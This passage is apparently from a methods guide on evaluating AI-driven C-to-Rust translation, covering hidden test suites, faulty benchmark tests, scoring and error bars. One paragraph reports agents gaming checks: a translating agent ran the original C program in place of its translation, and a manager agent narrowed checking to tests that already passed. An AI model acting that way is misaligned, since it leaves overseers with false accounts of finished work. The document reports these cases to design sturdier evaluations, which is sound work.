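When the development and holdout scores agree, the analyst sees only the development score and learns almost nothing about the holdout. When they disagree, the analyst learns that the development score was misleading, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the analyst needs a new holdout. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

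Translation teams can use the principle more easily than the algorithm. The algorithm's mathematical guarantee assumes both sets are random samples from the same source, but handwritten tests are not random samples. Most of Reboot's hidden suites have about 200 tests, and at that size the noise the algorithm adds would also obscure differences of a few points.

The theory covers only the case where the developer sees scores, and a failing input reveals much more than a score. Suppose a translation fails 20 of 100 hidden tests, and the developer reads the failures and writes narrow fixes for 15 of them. The score rises to 95%, but the pass rate on new inputs might rise only from 80% to 82%. The developer has improved the program but has also turned the hidden tests into given tests.

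A suite also stops being useful when translations outgrow it, as those of the adversarial system ACToR nearly did.

### Preparing for one final run

Most teams will want to adjust their prompts and settings after seeing how a translation does on unfamiliar inputs. They need a development split for this, a set of tests that the repair loop never runs but that people may consult during tuning. The final suite stays separate, and nobody looks at its results until tuning is over.

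If the tests come in families, the team should keep each family on one side of the split. Each of Reboot's hidden suites, for example, grew from about ten handwritten programs into 126 to 218 tests. A random split would put variations of the same program on both sides, so tuning on one half would raise the score on the other. In a benchmark of many programs, the team should keep all of a program's tests on the same side, because advice that someone adds to a prompt after studying one program can affect every test of that program.

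The harness needs a trial run on the development tests, with both the source program and a finished translation. This should reveal problems like those behind Reboot's starred scores before anyone sees a final result. The team can then choose the version to test, write down the rule for counting crashes and timeouts, and run the final suite once. If the harness still fails, the team can repair it and rerun the suite, as long as they leave the translation unchanged and report what happened.

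As with validation during repair, a script outside the agents' control should run the final tests from a fixed list. Reboot's attempts to translate pocketpy in one piece show why. In the first attempt, the translating agent at one point ran the original C program in place of a translation. In the second, the manager agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed, and a new manager did the same when the system repeated the check. The translation actually passed 50 of the 83 given tests and 99 of the 203 hidden ones. The evaluators kept the hidden suite outside the system, so the manager could not narrow it.

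If the final run exposes a bug, the team should fix it. The published score then applies only to the version before the fix, and scoring the new version requires new tests. These are easier to write in translation than in most software testing, because the source program supplies the expected outputs. A team that has written an input generator can use it to produce a new batch for each release. Batches from the same generator will miss the same kinds of input, so someone should occasionally write a different generator or add new kinds of input by hand.

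Publishing the tests lets other people check them, but it also lets developers tune their systems on them, and the tests may end up in the training data of later models. It is therefore better to publish them after the final run. Before then, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the suite, a short code that would change if anyone edited a test. Readers can later use it to confirm that the published tests are the ones the team had at the start. The published suite is still useful for development, but new systems need a new final suite.

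Building a hidden suite takes less time than the translation itself. Each of Reboot's suites took 10 to 20 hours of work per interpreter, compared with the 28 to 90 hours that its agents spent on a translation.

### Hidden tests are samples too

Like a given suite, a hidden suite runs the two programs on only some inputs, so it cannot show with certainty whether they agree on the rest.

The objection is right. If a translation fails on one input in a thousand, a suite of 200 randomly chosen inputs has an 82% chance of missing the fault, and it takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. Real suites are also not random samples. If the test writer never thinks of text containing a zero byte, adding more tests of the same kind won't find the faults that such text triggers. Hassnain's re-test of ACTOR's output, described earlier, found 26 faulty translations that had passed TRACTOR's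 hidden tests.

Despite this objection, hidden tests are more informative than given tests, because the repair loop has not selected for translations that pass the hidden ones. A translation that still has many faults will probably fail some of them, as Reboot's did. A single disagreement on a valid input proves that the two programs are not equivalent, whereas passing any number of tests does not prove equivalence.

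Gao and colleagues suggest that their system could also use relational verification, which means trying to prove mathematically that two programs behave alike on every input. For some small functions, a test program can try every input instead. The sound-card function that packs four bytes into a number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. At ten million comparisons a second, a test program could run the C and Rust versions on all of them in about seven minutes, so that function wouldn't need a hidden suite.

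## When the hidden tests are wrong

A hidden test fails when the translation's output differs from the expected output, and either can be wrong. A team that always blames the translation will report overfitting that didn't happen. The best-documented case is CRUST-Bench, a benchmark of 100 C projects with tests that researchers rewrote in Rust by hand.

### How people adapted the tests

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses projects from GitHub that average 958 lines of C, the largest having 25,436. For each project, the researchers wrote a Rust interface with empty function bodies. The interface defines the data types and function signatures that every translation has to use. They wanted the interfaces to look like normal safe Rust, so where a C function takes a raw pointer, the Rust version may take a vector of bytes.

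The C tests can't call functions like these, so the same people rewrote the tests in Rust. Writing the interface and tests took about an hour and a half per project, and the first author reviewed all 100. The researchers also compiled each interface with its tests, which shows that the types fit together but not that the expected values are right. For 20 projects they also wrote a full Rust implementation, which passed every test. They describe no such check for the other 80. Even for the 20, this check is weaker evidence than running the C would have been, because someone who writes Rust to satisfy a test can adopt a wrong expected value without noticing.

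The handmade Rust interfaces can also differ from the C code. *&inator* (2026) presents a tool that derives Rust interfaces from C code, and its results largely match the few handmade ones it was compared with. But the handmade interface for `leftpad`, which pads a string to a fixed length, leaves out the parameter for the destination's size, so no test written against it can vary that size. The handmade interface for a tree library leaves out a field that the C code uses to mark missing nodes.

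Khatry and colleagues ran each model in three settings. In the first, the model made one attempt. In "compiler repair", it then got three rounds of compiler errors. In "test repair", the prompt also contained the test files, the failures and an instruction not to change the tests. The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o1, solved 15, 28 and 37 projects respectively. These scores are out of date, but the settings are still in use. The benchmark's tests are given to the model in test repair. They should be hidden in the other two settings, but the paper is unclear on this. Its description of the setup lists the tests among the materials that models received, while the printed prompt for the first attempt mentions only the C files and the interface.

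### Fifty-six projects or eighty-two

Schesch and Ernst ran several systems on CRUST-Bench with and without its tests. They excluded 13 projects with faulty test suites, leaving 87. Without the benchmark's tests, their system, ACTOR, still had the tests it generates in its validation step.

| System | Projects passed, tests hidden | Projects passed, tests shown |
|---|---|---|
| ACTOR, run with Kiro | 56 | 82 |
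| ACTOR, run with Claude Code | 56 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 7 |

(Gemini often ignored the required output format, so its row says little about translation. Newer models have replaced all of these.)

Wrong tests explain much of what looks like overfitting in ACTOR's results. The agent tests and accepts its own work, then passes only 56 of 87 hidden suites. Schesch and Ernst inspected the 26 projects that the Kiro version passed only when it could see the tests. They compared each failing test with the C code and, in several cases, compiled and ran the C. In 21 projects, the expected value could not be derived from the C. The other five had real translation errors. Of the 30 percentage points between the scores with and without access to the tests, about 24 come from the tests and six from the translations.

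Five of the 87 translations failed to build when the tests were hidden, but all 87 built when the tests were shown. Schesch and Ernst don't mention build failures in their account of the 26 projects, so it isn't clear whether any of those five are among the 26.

Schesch and Ernst identified the 13 excluded suites by investigating cases where ACTOR's translation failed a test and finding that the translation was right. They reported the suites to the benchmark's authors, who acknowledged and fixed the problems, but the experiments used the older version. The article describes these suites once as containing errors and once as requiring behaviour that safe Rust can't express, and in either case no faithful translation could pass them.

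From the 13 faulty suites, Schesch and Ernst conclude that people translated the test suites correctly only 87% of the time, and they take this as an argument for automatic translation. Adding the other 21 brings the total to 34 out of 100 and lowers the human success rate to 66%. That rate isn't a fair measure of human skill, because the C projects average 76 test cases each and a single wrong value makes a whole suite faulty.

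### A trailing newline and a rounding error

Simple_Config is a C library for configuration files. It prints a newline after each entry. The project's own C test accepts this because it compares only the beginning of the output with the expected text. The Rust test compares the whole output with a constant that has no newline at the end. Suppose the entry is `port=80` (a made-up value). Three ways of testing it give different results:

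| The Rust program prints | Compare the beginning only | Compare all of it with the benchmark's constant | Compare all of it with the C program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `port=80` and a newline, as in C | pass | fail | pass |
| `port=80` alone | pass | pass | fail |

The benchmark's version of the test fails the faithful translation and passes the unfaithful one. Whoever adapted the test probably thought an exact comparison was an improvement, and it would have been if they had got the constant by running the C code.

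Math_Library_in_C has a subtler problem. Its C code adds up intermediate results in 80-bit floating-point numbers, which are more precise than the usual 64-bit kind, and its tests allow only a tiny error. Rust has no standard 80-bit type, so the interface uses 64 bits, but the tolerance stayed the same.

For example, adding 0.1 ten times in 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, about 10⁻¹⁶ short of 1. In 80-bit arithmetic the error is below 10⁻¹⁸. A test that allows an error of 10⁻¹⁷ will therefore pass the 80-bit C code and fail a line-by-line translation into 64-bit Rust. According to Schesch and Ernst, the C project's own suite would fail at 64 bits too. A translator that has seen the test could pass it by using a different algorithm or by returning the expected constants.

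Both mistakes were possible because the Rust tests can't run on the C program. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this problem. A translated library has to offer the same functions to C callers as the original, so one test program can load either version. An automatic job runs the tests on the C programs every time someone changes the benchmark, so a wrong expected value shows up before the tests are used on any translator. But about half of ACTOR's code for TRACTOR is unsafe, largely because of the C interface, compared with 1% on CRUST-Bench.

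### Does the gap measure weak self-made tests?

In their discussion of limitations, Schesch and Ernst also interpret the 56-to-82 gap as a measure of how much the agent's own tests miss.

Their own count contradicts most of that. ACTOR gets its expected outputs by running the C code, so every test it wrote for Simple_Config would expect the newline. Better tests of its own could have caught at most the five real errors, which account for six points out of 30.

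Schesch and Ernst also argue that the faulty expectations limit how many projects any system that sees only the C can pass, and observe that no system passed more than 56. But if 21 of the 87 projects are impossible for such a system, the limit is 66, ten more than ACTOR passed. The translation errors account for five of those ten. ACTOR failed the other five even when it could see the tests, and they don't explain why.

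The figure of 21 is also uncertain. The people who sorted the failures had built the translator, and they ran the C in only some of the cases. A wrong expected value can also hide a real fault, because a failed assertion in Rust normally ends the test and the later assertions never run. Correcting the value and rerunning the suite would show whether those assertions pass. If all 21 translations are as faithful as Schesch and Ernst report, ACTOR's score with hidden tests should be 77 out of 87, or 89%.

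ACTOR's self-made tests may still be weak. The better evidence for this is Hassnain's re-test, described earlier, which found faults in 26 translations that had passed both ACTOR's validation and the TRACTOR benchmark's hidden tests.

### Failures caused by the test setup

A test can have the right expected value and still fail a correct translation if the harness builds or runs the program incorrectly. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, looked for such cases in 6,164 translations between C, C++, Java, Python and Go. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations had failed, and the researchers inspected 150 by hand. They attributed a failure to the evaluation only if the program passed after they changed the setup without changing the translated code.

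They sort what they found into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pipeline faults, which would hit any model | a C program that uses mathematical functions, compiled without the option that links the maths library; a time limit set for fast C++ and applied to Python |
| Model-dependent faults | explanatory text mixed into the code; a correct function that the program never calls; tests that a model converted wrongly from Python to Java |
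| Real translation limits | −7 % 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in C and Java; `round(2.5)` is 2 in Python and 3 in C |

The middle group mixes faulty tests with translation errors, so it needs splitting before anyone uses it to excuse a translator. A wrongly converted test is a faulty test, even if a model converted it. Such conversions spoiled 5–10% of the cases in one benchmark, EvalPlus, but under 1% when the prompt specified the target data types. Leaving out the call to the main function is a translation error, even if a simple script could add it, because the program then prints nothing. The "limits" in the last row are translation errors too, since a careful translator can reproduce Python's remainder or rounding with a few extra lines.

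Rabbi and colleagues call the number of false failures significant but don't give a count for each group, so nobody can use the study to correct a published success rate. Three people each judged a separate part of the sample, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. The models are also old, but the findings about missing libraries and unsuitable time limits should apply to newer models because those problems don't depend on the model.

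### When the Rust behaves better than the C

Schesch and Ernst list 30 causes of ACTOR's failures on TRACTOR. Twelve are the same kind of copying mistake in SPHINCS+. In 11 others, they consider the Rust arguably better than the C. Nine of these 11 involve the kinds of unusual input described earlier. In one program, for example, the C splits a long line in two and treats the second half as a new, nonsensical command, while the Rust reads the whole line.

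The remaining two involve behaviour that the C programmer may never have thought about. One C program prints its entire input when the search pattern is empty, while the Rust version prompts for another pattern. Another C program accepts a city with no name, while the Rust version rejects it. The code doesn't show whether anyone relies on either behaviour.

The benchmark counted all 11 as wrong, which is the right way to score them. Under ACTOR's own prompt for libraries, the agent must reproduce incorrect behaviour exactly, and a scorer who accepted improvements would have to decide case by case what counts as an improvement. A team replacing a real program, however, can keep the better behaviour, provided that someone who knows the program's users makes the decision and records it as a change.

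### Judging a failed hidden test

The following procedure separates these cases. It costs a few minutes per failure when the source program is easy to run.

**Running the source program on the test's input can show whether the test is wrong.** The run needs the build options and environment that the test assumes. In one TRACTOR program, all the work happened inside `assert()` statements, which a normal release build removes, so ACTOR produced an empty translation. If the test exists only in Rust, a short C program can call the same function with the same arguments. If the C doesn't produce the expected output, the test needs correcting, as with the stored answers in AdaTrans that the C programs didn't reproduce.

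**Check that the input is valid.** Hassnain accepts a difference only if the C passes these checks on that input:

```
GCC and Clang, address and undefined-behaviour sanitizers:  no reports
-O0, -O1 and -O2:                                           same results
-fsigned-char and -funsigned-char:                          same results
```

Sanitizers are compiler options that add run-time checks for illegal operations. The last line is there because a plain `char` can be negative with some C compilers but not others. If a check fails or times out, the input doesn't count.

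These checks don't catch everything. Hassnain excluded two apparent defects by hand: the out-of-range `atoi` call mentioned earlier, and a case where the C code read leftover data from memory. It therefore helps to read the library functions' manual pages and the program's comments, which may rule the input out. Few differences are invalid in this way if the input generator is sensible. Of Hassnain's 180 candidate defects, 12 were excluded because of undefined behaviour or a broken precondition. A careless fuzzer will produce more invalid differences, and *MatchFixAgent* names invalid fuzzing inputs as a common source of false alarms.

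Okhravi and colleagues are stricter in principle. They define the correct output as whatever the C program prints when compiled with Clang, even if it results from undefined behaviour, because they consider a translation that silently changes behaviour dangerous. In practice, they mark tests with known undefined behaviour and leave them out of the automatic score. Three of ACTOR's listed failures still involved undefined behaviour, so some tests presumably went unmarked. Leaving such tests out makes the score fairer, but somebody should still look at them if the program is in daily use, since its users depend on what it does rather than on what the C standard guarantees.

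**The comparison rule may be too strict.** Comparing the two outputs by eye can show whether a user would care about the difference. Differences in process numbers, dates and the last digit of a floating-point result often cause false alarms. TRACTOR lets a test give a pattern in place of exact text for such output. In four of the systems that Hassnain re-tested, he accepts floating-point results that agree to about one part in a million. A time limit is also part of the rule. Anyone who loosens a rule should rerun the whole suite for every system under comparison, because the looser rule may also hide real faults.

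**Decide what went wrong.** By now the input is valid and the comparison is fair, and what remains is usually clear:

| Source program's output | Translation's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| differs from the expected output | same as the source program's | wrong test |
| differs from the expected output | differs from the source program's | wrong test, and a wrong translation as well |
| matches the expected output | differs | wrong translation, unless the translator lacked a requirement |

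An unstated requirement is one that the team wants met but that the translator could not have learned from the source program or the instructions. Schesch and Ernst deliberately produced an example by translating TRACTOR's libraries with the prompt meant for stand-alone programs, and only 4 of 149 passed. The agent wrote reasonable Rust, but nobody had told it that C programs had to be able to call the result. The remedy is to add the requirement to the instructions and translate again. The old score should stay on record as a failure of the instructions.

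A test that looks wrong may reflect a requirement nobody wrote down. If the new Rust program that will use Simple_Config adds its own newlines, the benchmark's constant is what the team wants, and the C code is no longer the right oracle for that output. Only someone who knows the plan can tell, so a model shouldn't decide. Models are useful for finding the line of code responsible, but less reliable as judges. MatchFixAgent's verdicts differed from those of earlier checking tools on 27.2% of the 1,571 function pairs where both gave a verdict. When people investigated the disagreements, MatchFixAgent was right in 60.7% and wrong in the rest.

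People disagree as well. In one of Hassnain's checks, an author labeled 12 cases without seeing an AI assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects but disagreed on whether to count two of the cases. For a score that matters, two people should judge the disputed failures separately, preferably without knowing which system produced each translation.

Reviewing only the failures biases the results, because it can raise a score but never lower it. The unfaithful version of Simple_Config passes its wrong test, so a review of failures would miss it. It is much better to run the source program on the entire hidden suite before the final run, as Reboot's developers did. If errors still turn up later, the team should correct the tests for all systems and publish the scores from before and after the correction.

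### When the translator may see the tests

Showing tests to the translator is legitimate when they contain requirements that the source program doesn't. That happens whenever the translation is supposed to differ from the original, for instance because it has a new interface or the owners want a known bug fixed. The tests are then part of the specification, and an evaluation that hid them would only measure how well the translator guesses the missing requirements.

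Stating the requirement in words is often better. For Simple_Config, the translator needs only the sentence "Entries have no trailing newline", and the tests stay hidden. Schesch and Ernst similarly edited ACTOR's prompts to explain CRUST-Bench's rules on linking and test files. If words are not precise enough, the team can show the translator one or two examples of each requirement and hold back others of the same kind.

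A result obtained this way should be reported separately. ACTOR's 82 out of 87 is a pass rate on tests it was given. No hidden tests remained, so the result can't show how many of the 26 extra passes came from general repairs and how many from code written to fit particular test values.

The 82 is also a poor measure of faithfulness. According to Schesch and Ernst, 21 of those translations pass because they meet expectations that the C doesn't support. Some of these departures from the C are surely harmless, but a team that wanted an exact replacement would have done better in those 21 projects with the translations that failed.

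A clear report of such an experiment would include both results, 56 of 87 projects passing with the tests hidden and 82 with the tests shown, and would explain that they differ because 21 of the suites contain expected values that can't be derived from the C code. It would also list the excluded suites with a reason for each. CRUST-Bench's public leaderboard labels its test-repair results, which is good practice, but it counts all 100 projects. Schesch and Ernst think the 13 faulty suites probably count there as failures for every system, so the leaderboard's percentages aren't comparable with theirs even when the setting is the same.

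## Scoring a translation and comparing systems

Reboot's six interpreter translations passed 820 of their 1,096 hidden tests, or 74.8%. The average of the six pass rates, which weights each interpreter equally, is 75.8%. None of the six interpreters passed every hidden test.

All three scores are correct. The share of tests passed gives the most weight to programs with the most tests. The average pass rate per program describes how a typical program fares. The share of programs that pass every test is closest to what a team needs before it replaces working software.

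The first two scores are close here only because the suites are similar in size. Suppose one program passes all 900 of its tests and nine others each pass five of their ten. Together, the programs pass 95% of the tests, but the average pass rate per program is 55%.

The strictest score also depends on how many tests each program has. A translation that is right on 95% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten independent tests and a 5% chance of passing 60. Adding tests therefore lowers the share of programs that pass them all, even if the translations stay the same, so two benchmarks that use this score can differ greatly in difficulty.

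Vals AI reports three measures for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models write whole programs from scratch: the share of tasks that pass every hidden test, the share that pass at least 95% of them, and the average pass rate per task. Reporting several measures would also help with the 13 difficult TRACTOR programs that Farrukh and colleagues translated with ORBIT, where 69% of the programs passed every test but the average pass rate was 80%.

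A system's pass rate also depends on which cases are counted. SmartC2Rust, one of the systems that Schesch and Ernst tested on TRACTOR, needs a runnable program and can't handle the libraries that make up much of the benchmark. It passed 40 cases, which is 12% of all 338 but 83% of the 48 that compiled. The 12% figure is the useful one for a team with both programs and libraries, while the 83% figure is a better measure of the quality of the code SmartC2Rust does produce.

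Hassnain counts defects instead of failed tests. A defect is one faulty mechanism in the Rust code, however many inputs trigger it. In one translated library, a single defect made 12 of 360 test cases differ, but with different inputs it could have been two or 200. Defect counts give a better idea of how much repair work remains, but someone has to read the code to produce them.

### How one program changes the TRACTOR ranking

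In TRACTOR, Okhravi and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it matches the C program on all its tests. The configurations of the digital-signature program SPHINCS+ make up 128 of the 338 cases. The table compares the rule-based translator c2rust with Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR, run with three agent programs.

| System | All 338 cases | Without SPHINCS+ (210) | SPHINCS+ as one program (211) |
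|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 325 (96.2%) | 197 (93.8%) | 198 (93.8%) |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 (94.4%) | 203 (96.7%) | 203 (96.2%) |
| ACTOR with Codex | 244 (72.2%) | 200 (95.2%) | 200 (94.8%) |
| c2rust | 204 (60.4%) | 204 (97.1%) | 204 (96.7%) |

c2rust is last in the first column and first in the other two. It failed all 128 configurations for one reason. SPHINCS+ declares a function called `randombytes` in two files with different return types, and c2rust copied both declarations literally. The Codex version of ACTOR failed 84 configurations because it reproduced only one of the program's hash functions correctly.

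c2rust's lead of six programs out of 211 over the Kiro version doesn't make it the better translator. The difference could easily be chance, and about 70% of c2rust's Rust is unsafe, compared with 50% for ACTOR. But ACTOR's lead of 121 cases in the first column comes entirely from SPHINCS+.

A company that ships signature software in many configurations would have good reason to count them all. Okhravi and colleagues also modified SPHINCS+ to test how translators handle configurations, and they list it as a separate "milestone project". For most readers, separate scores for SPHINCS+ and the other 210 cases would be clearest, because a single program accounts for 38% of the combined total.

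### Error bars

A hidden pass rate is only a rough estimate when the test suite is small. If a translation fails on a share *p* of inputs, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 60 tests, that chance is about 5% when *p* is 4.9%. A translation that passes all 60 could therefore still fail on about one input in 20.

Under the rule of three, if a translation passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Each of the six Unix utilities used to evaluate the adversarial system ACToR has at least 60 hidden tests. For a utility with exactly 60, a perfect score would put the upper limit at about 5%.

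When some tests fail, the usual 95% interval for a pass rate *p* is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The feature-by-feature translation of mujs passed 163 of 218 hidden tests, which gives 75% plus or minus 6 points, or roughly 69% to 81%. The version that Reboot translated in one piece passed 143, which gives 66% plus or minus 6 points, or roughly 59% to 72%. (The formula is unreliable when there are only a few failures. Statistical software offers exact intervals for those cases.)

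The two intervals overlap, but the translations could still differ in quality. The right way to compare them is to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. If the scores came from separate sets of 218 tests, the difference would be 9 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. That would be reasonable evidence of a real difference, though its size would remain very uncertain.

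In fact both translations ran on the same tests, so it is better to compare them test by test. Let *b* be the number of tests that only the first translation passes and *c* the number that only the second passes. The difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The published totals show that *b* − *c* is 20 but don't give *b* or *c*. Several combinations are possible:

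| Only the first passes | Only the second passes | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 4 to 14 points |
| 50 | 30 | 1 to 17 points |
| 75 | 55 | −1 to 19 points |

The evidence is much stronger in the first row than in the last, where the interval includes zero. Readers can do this calculation themselves when a team publishes a pass or fail for every test. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does it from a table of individual results instead of two overall scores.

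Detecting small improvements takes a large test suite. If each translation is run on a separate set of tests, a team needs about 1,100 tests per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 75% to 80%. Running both translations on the same tests reduces this number, often considerably, but a team with only 200 tests will still miss many real five-point improvements.

### When the tests are not independent

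These calculations assume that the tests are independent random samples of the inputs the program receives in real use. Handwritten test suites break this assumption because a good test writer aims for variety and includes many more unusual inputs than users would supply.

Suppose a translation is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and 50% of unusual ones. If one input in ten is unusual in practice, the translation will be right 94% of the time, but it will score about 75% on a test suite with equal numbers of both. Adding more tests in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval around 75% without moving the score closer to 94%.

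To estimate how often users will see a failure, a team can sample inputs at random from the program's logs, if it has them and privacy rules allow it. It should still keep the handmade suite, since a failure on a rare input can cause serious damage, and report the two results separately.

Tests also tend to pass or fail in groups. If a JavaScript interpreter handles regular expressions wrongly, most tests that use them will fail. The 218 tests for mujs grew from about ten handwritten programs, so they form roughly ten groups of 22.

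A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each family and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Nobody has published *ρ* for these suites. If it were 0.2, the variance would be about five times larger, the 218 tests would give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval for mujs would widen from ±6 points to ±13. If every family passed or failed as a whole (*ρ* = 1), the 218 tests would give only as much information as ten independent ones.

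Tests of the same program also form a group of related results, and SPHINCS+ is an extreme case. According to *evalci*, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that error bars on language-model evaluations can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related results.

Treating each program as a single result avoids most of this problem. On the 57 utilities, ACToR beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 32 programs, lost on three and tied on 22. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 35 programs that weren't tied would happen less than once in a million comparisons. The count is strong evidence that ACToR did better on those tests, but it doesn't measure by how much.

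### Repeating the translation

The intervals so far account only for the choice of tests. Running the same system on the same program again will produce different Rust code, and its score may change. Schesch and Ernst removed the instruction in ACTOR's prompt that told the agent to split its work into subtasks. The system then passed six fewer TRACTOR cases and four more CRUST-Bench projects, and they attribute both changes to ordinary variation between runs. The Kiro and Claude Code versions also differ by six cases on the full benchmark, which isn't a good reason to prefer either.

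Three runs are enough to show whether the results vary much, but too few to estimate the average precisely. Li and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.9 points for ACToR. With that much variation, the 95% confidence interval for a program's average is nearly ±5 points after three runs and ±1.4 points after ten.

Some systems are cheap enough to run several times. Five runs of ACTOR on all of TRACTOR would cost under $500 with Kiro, but nearly $3,000 with Claude Code. Reboot is much slower and more expensive, but a few runs on the smallest program would at least give an idea of how much its results vary.

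The average score over several runs measures the system's performance. A team about to deploy one particular translation needs that translation's own score, not the average.

### Relative pass rate

A fair comparison requires testing every system's translations on the same independent suite. ACToR's 57 Unix utilities had no such suite, so Li and colleagues ran each system's translations on tests that another system had generated.

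Write *T*_B for the tests that system B generated. The relative pass rate of system A on them is

number of tests in *T*_B that A's translation passes / number of tests in *T*_B

Scoring each system on the other's tests is sensible because it needs no handwritten tests, and A's repair loop has never seen the tests that B added. But comparing A's rate on B's tests with B's rate on A's tests can mislead, because the two sets may differ in difficulty, as they did for ACToR and its coverage variant.

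The effect can be large even when the translations are equally good. Suppose both systems' translations pass 98% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones. System A searches for failures, so 80% of its tests are hard, while System B's tests are designed for coverage, so only 10% are hard.

| Translation | Tests | Calculation | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B's | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98% | 94% |
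| B | A's | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 98% | 68% |

A appears to lead by 26 points, although neither translation is better. ACToR's 36.7-point lead over the coverage variant on the 57 utilities has the same pattern, and nobody can tell from the two percentages alone how much of that lead comes from the translations rather than the tests.

Using tests from a third system removes this bias as long as the third system isn't closely related to either competitor. Combining both systems' tests doesn't help, because it favours whichever system generated more tests.

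### How shared seed tests inflate the score

A relative pass rate can also include tests that both systems were given. ACToR and the coverage variant both first had to pass the same 15 seed tests per program, so both get credit for those tests if they stay in the test sets.

This seems to have happened in the first version of the equal-cost comparison on the six smaller utilities, where the coverage variant ran for 25 rounds. Li and colleagues published different results for it in December 2025 and May 2026:

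| Comparison | December 2025 | May 2026 | Failures in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage variant on ACToR's tests | 165 of 267 (61.8%) | 75 of 177 (42.4%) | 102 |
| ACToR on the coverage variant's tests | 515 of 537 (95.9%) | 425 of 447 (95.1%) | 22 |

Both test sets shrank by exactly 90 tests, and the number of failures stayed the same, so the missing tests had all passed. Six programs with 15 seeds each have 90 seeds in total, so the first version probably counted the seeds and the second left them out. Li and colleagues don't state this in the paper.

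The effect follows a simple formula. Let *s* be the number of shared seeds, all of which pass, and *n* the number of other tests, of which a share *r* pass. The score with the seeds included is

*R* = (*s* + *rn*) / (*s* + *n*)

For the coverage variant, *s* is 90, *n* is 177 and *r* is 75/177, so *R* is 165/267, or 61.8%. The seeds raise the score by

*R* − *r* = *s*(1 − *r*) / (*s* + *n*)

Seed tests raise a weak translation's score the most, because it has the most failures to dilute. The seeds added 19.4 points to the coverage variant's score and only 0.8 to ACToR's, which narrowed ACToR's lead from 53 points to 34.

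The same formula explains another change between the versions. In December, the full ACToR passed 82% of the tests from the variant without a fuzzer, and that variant passed 81% of the full system's tests. Removing 90 seeds from sets of about 267 tests changes those figures to 73% and 71%, which match the results in the May version.

The formula fits the 57 larger utilities only approximately. Each program normally has 15 seed tests and 30 added tests, so the formula becomes *R* = (15 + 30*r*)/45.

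| System | May 2026 average (*r*) | Predicted with seeds (*R*) | December 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage variant | 58.4% | 72.3% | 71.3% |
| ACToR | 95.1% | 96.7% | 96.4% |

If every program had exactly those numbers of tests and passed all its seeds, the averages would match apart from rounding. Some programs may have had more or fewer tests, or a final translation may have failed a seed that an earlier one passed. Li and colleagues may also have made other changes between the versions.

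Some figures stayed the same in May, including those from the earlier run with Claude Sonnet 4, in which ACToR scored 93.9% and the coverage variant 75.0%. If these scores still include the seeds, the formula gives about 91% and 62.5% without them. The gap would then be around 28 points instead of 18.9, closer to the 36.7 points in the newer run. ACToR's unchanged 95.9% on the combined tests for the 57 utilities would drop by about one point if the seeds were removed.

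Anyone calculating a relative pass rate should first remove every test that either system was given at the start. If a published score includes shared seeds and gives the number of tests, rearranging the formula provides a quick correction:

*r* = (*R*(*s* + *n*) − *s*) / *n*

It works only if the translation passed all the seeds, so it is worth checking that the result is plausible.

### What to report

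A good report puts the given and hidden scores side by side, with counts as well as percentages. IARPA's *STONESOUP Test and Evaluation Phase 3 Final Report* (2014), a US government evaluation of tools that protect software from attack, gives both the count and the percentage: one tool passed 571 of 2,623 test cases, or 21.8%, with an interval of +1.4 and −1.3 points at 90% confidence. With the counts, a reader can check the calculation or convert the interval to another confidence level.

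For a translation system tested five times on one program, a complete entry might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Given tests | 45 of 45 passed in every run |
| Hidden tests | 69, 71, 66, 70 and 68 of 82 passed; average 84% |
| Uncertainty from the choice of tests | about 8 points either side, if the tests are independent |
| Variation between runs | standard deviation of 2.3 points |
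| Unit | one command-line input, with all outputs compared |
| Failed or abandoned runs | none |

The team should decide on the number of runs beforehand and report all of them. A run that crashes or produces no working translation should count as a failure. Otherwise, the average would include only the successful attempts.

A report on several programs should include a row for each, the average, and the number that passed every hidden test. If the tests come in families, listing each test's family lets readers calculate more realistic intervals. The most useful addition to a comparison between systems is a file with every system's result on every test, because readers can then compare the systems test by test and see whether a few programs account for most of the difference.

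## Checking a published success rate

A published success rate is the share of translations that passed some check, so it is only as reliable as that check. In November 2026, Hassnain examined the checks used for C-to-Rust systems, first by reading the papers and then by testing the released translations.

### Few developers test their own check

Hassnain selected his 34 systems from 69 candidates made public by the end of October 2026. In 25 of the 34, the repair loop runs the program on inputs. Only six of the 25 have reported results on inputs the loop never used, and for two of those the results cover just part of the evaluation. The six, all covered in earlier sections, are the adversarial system ACToR, Reboot, AdaTrans, ORBIT, Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR, and Gao and colleagues' pointer rewriter.

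In eight of the other nine systems, the repair loop doesn't run the code on any inputs, so any test is one it hasn't already used. The ninth, Heimdall, compares programs by mathematical proof. It is the only one of the 34 systems whose developers tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

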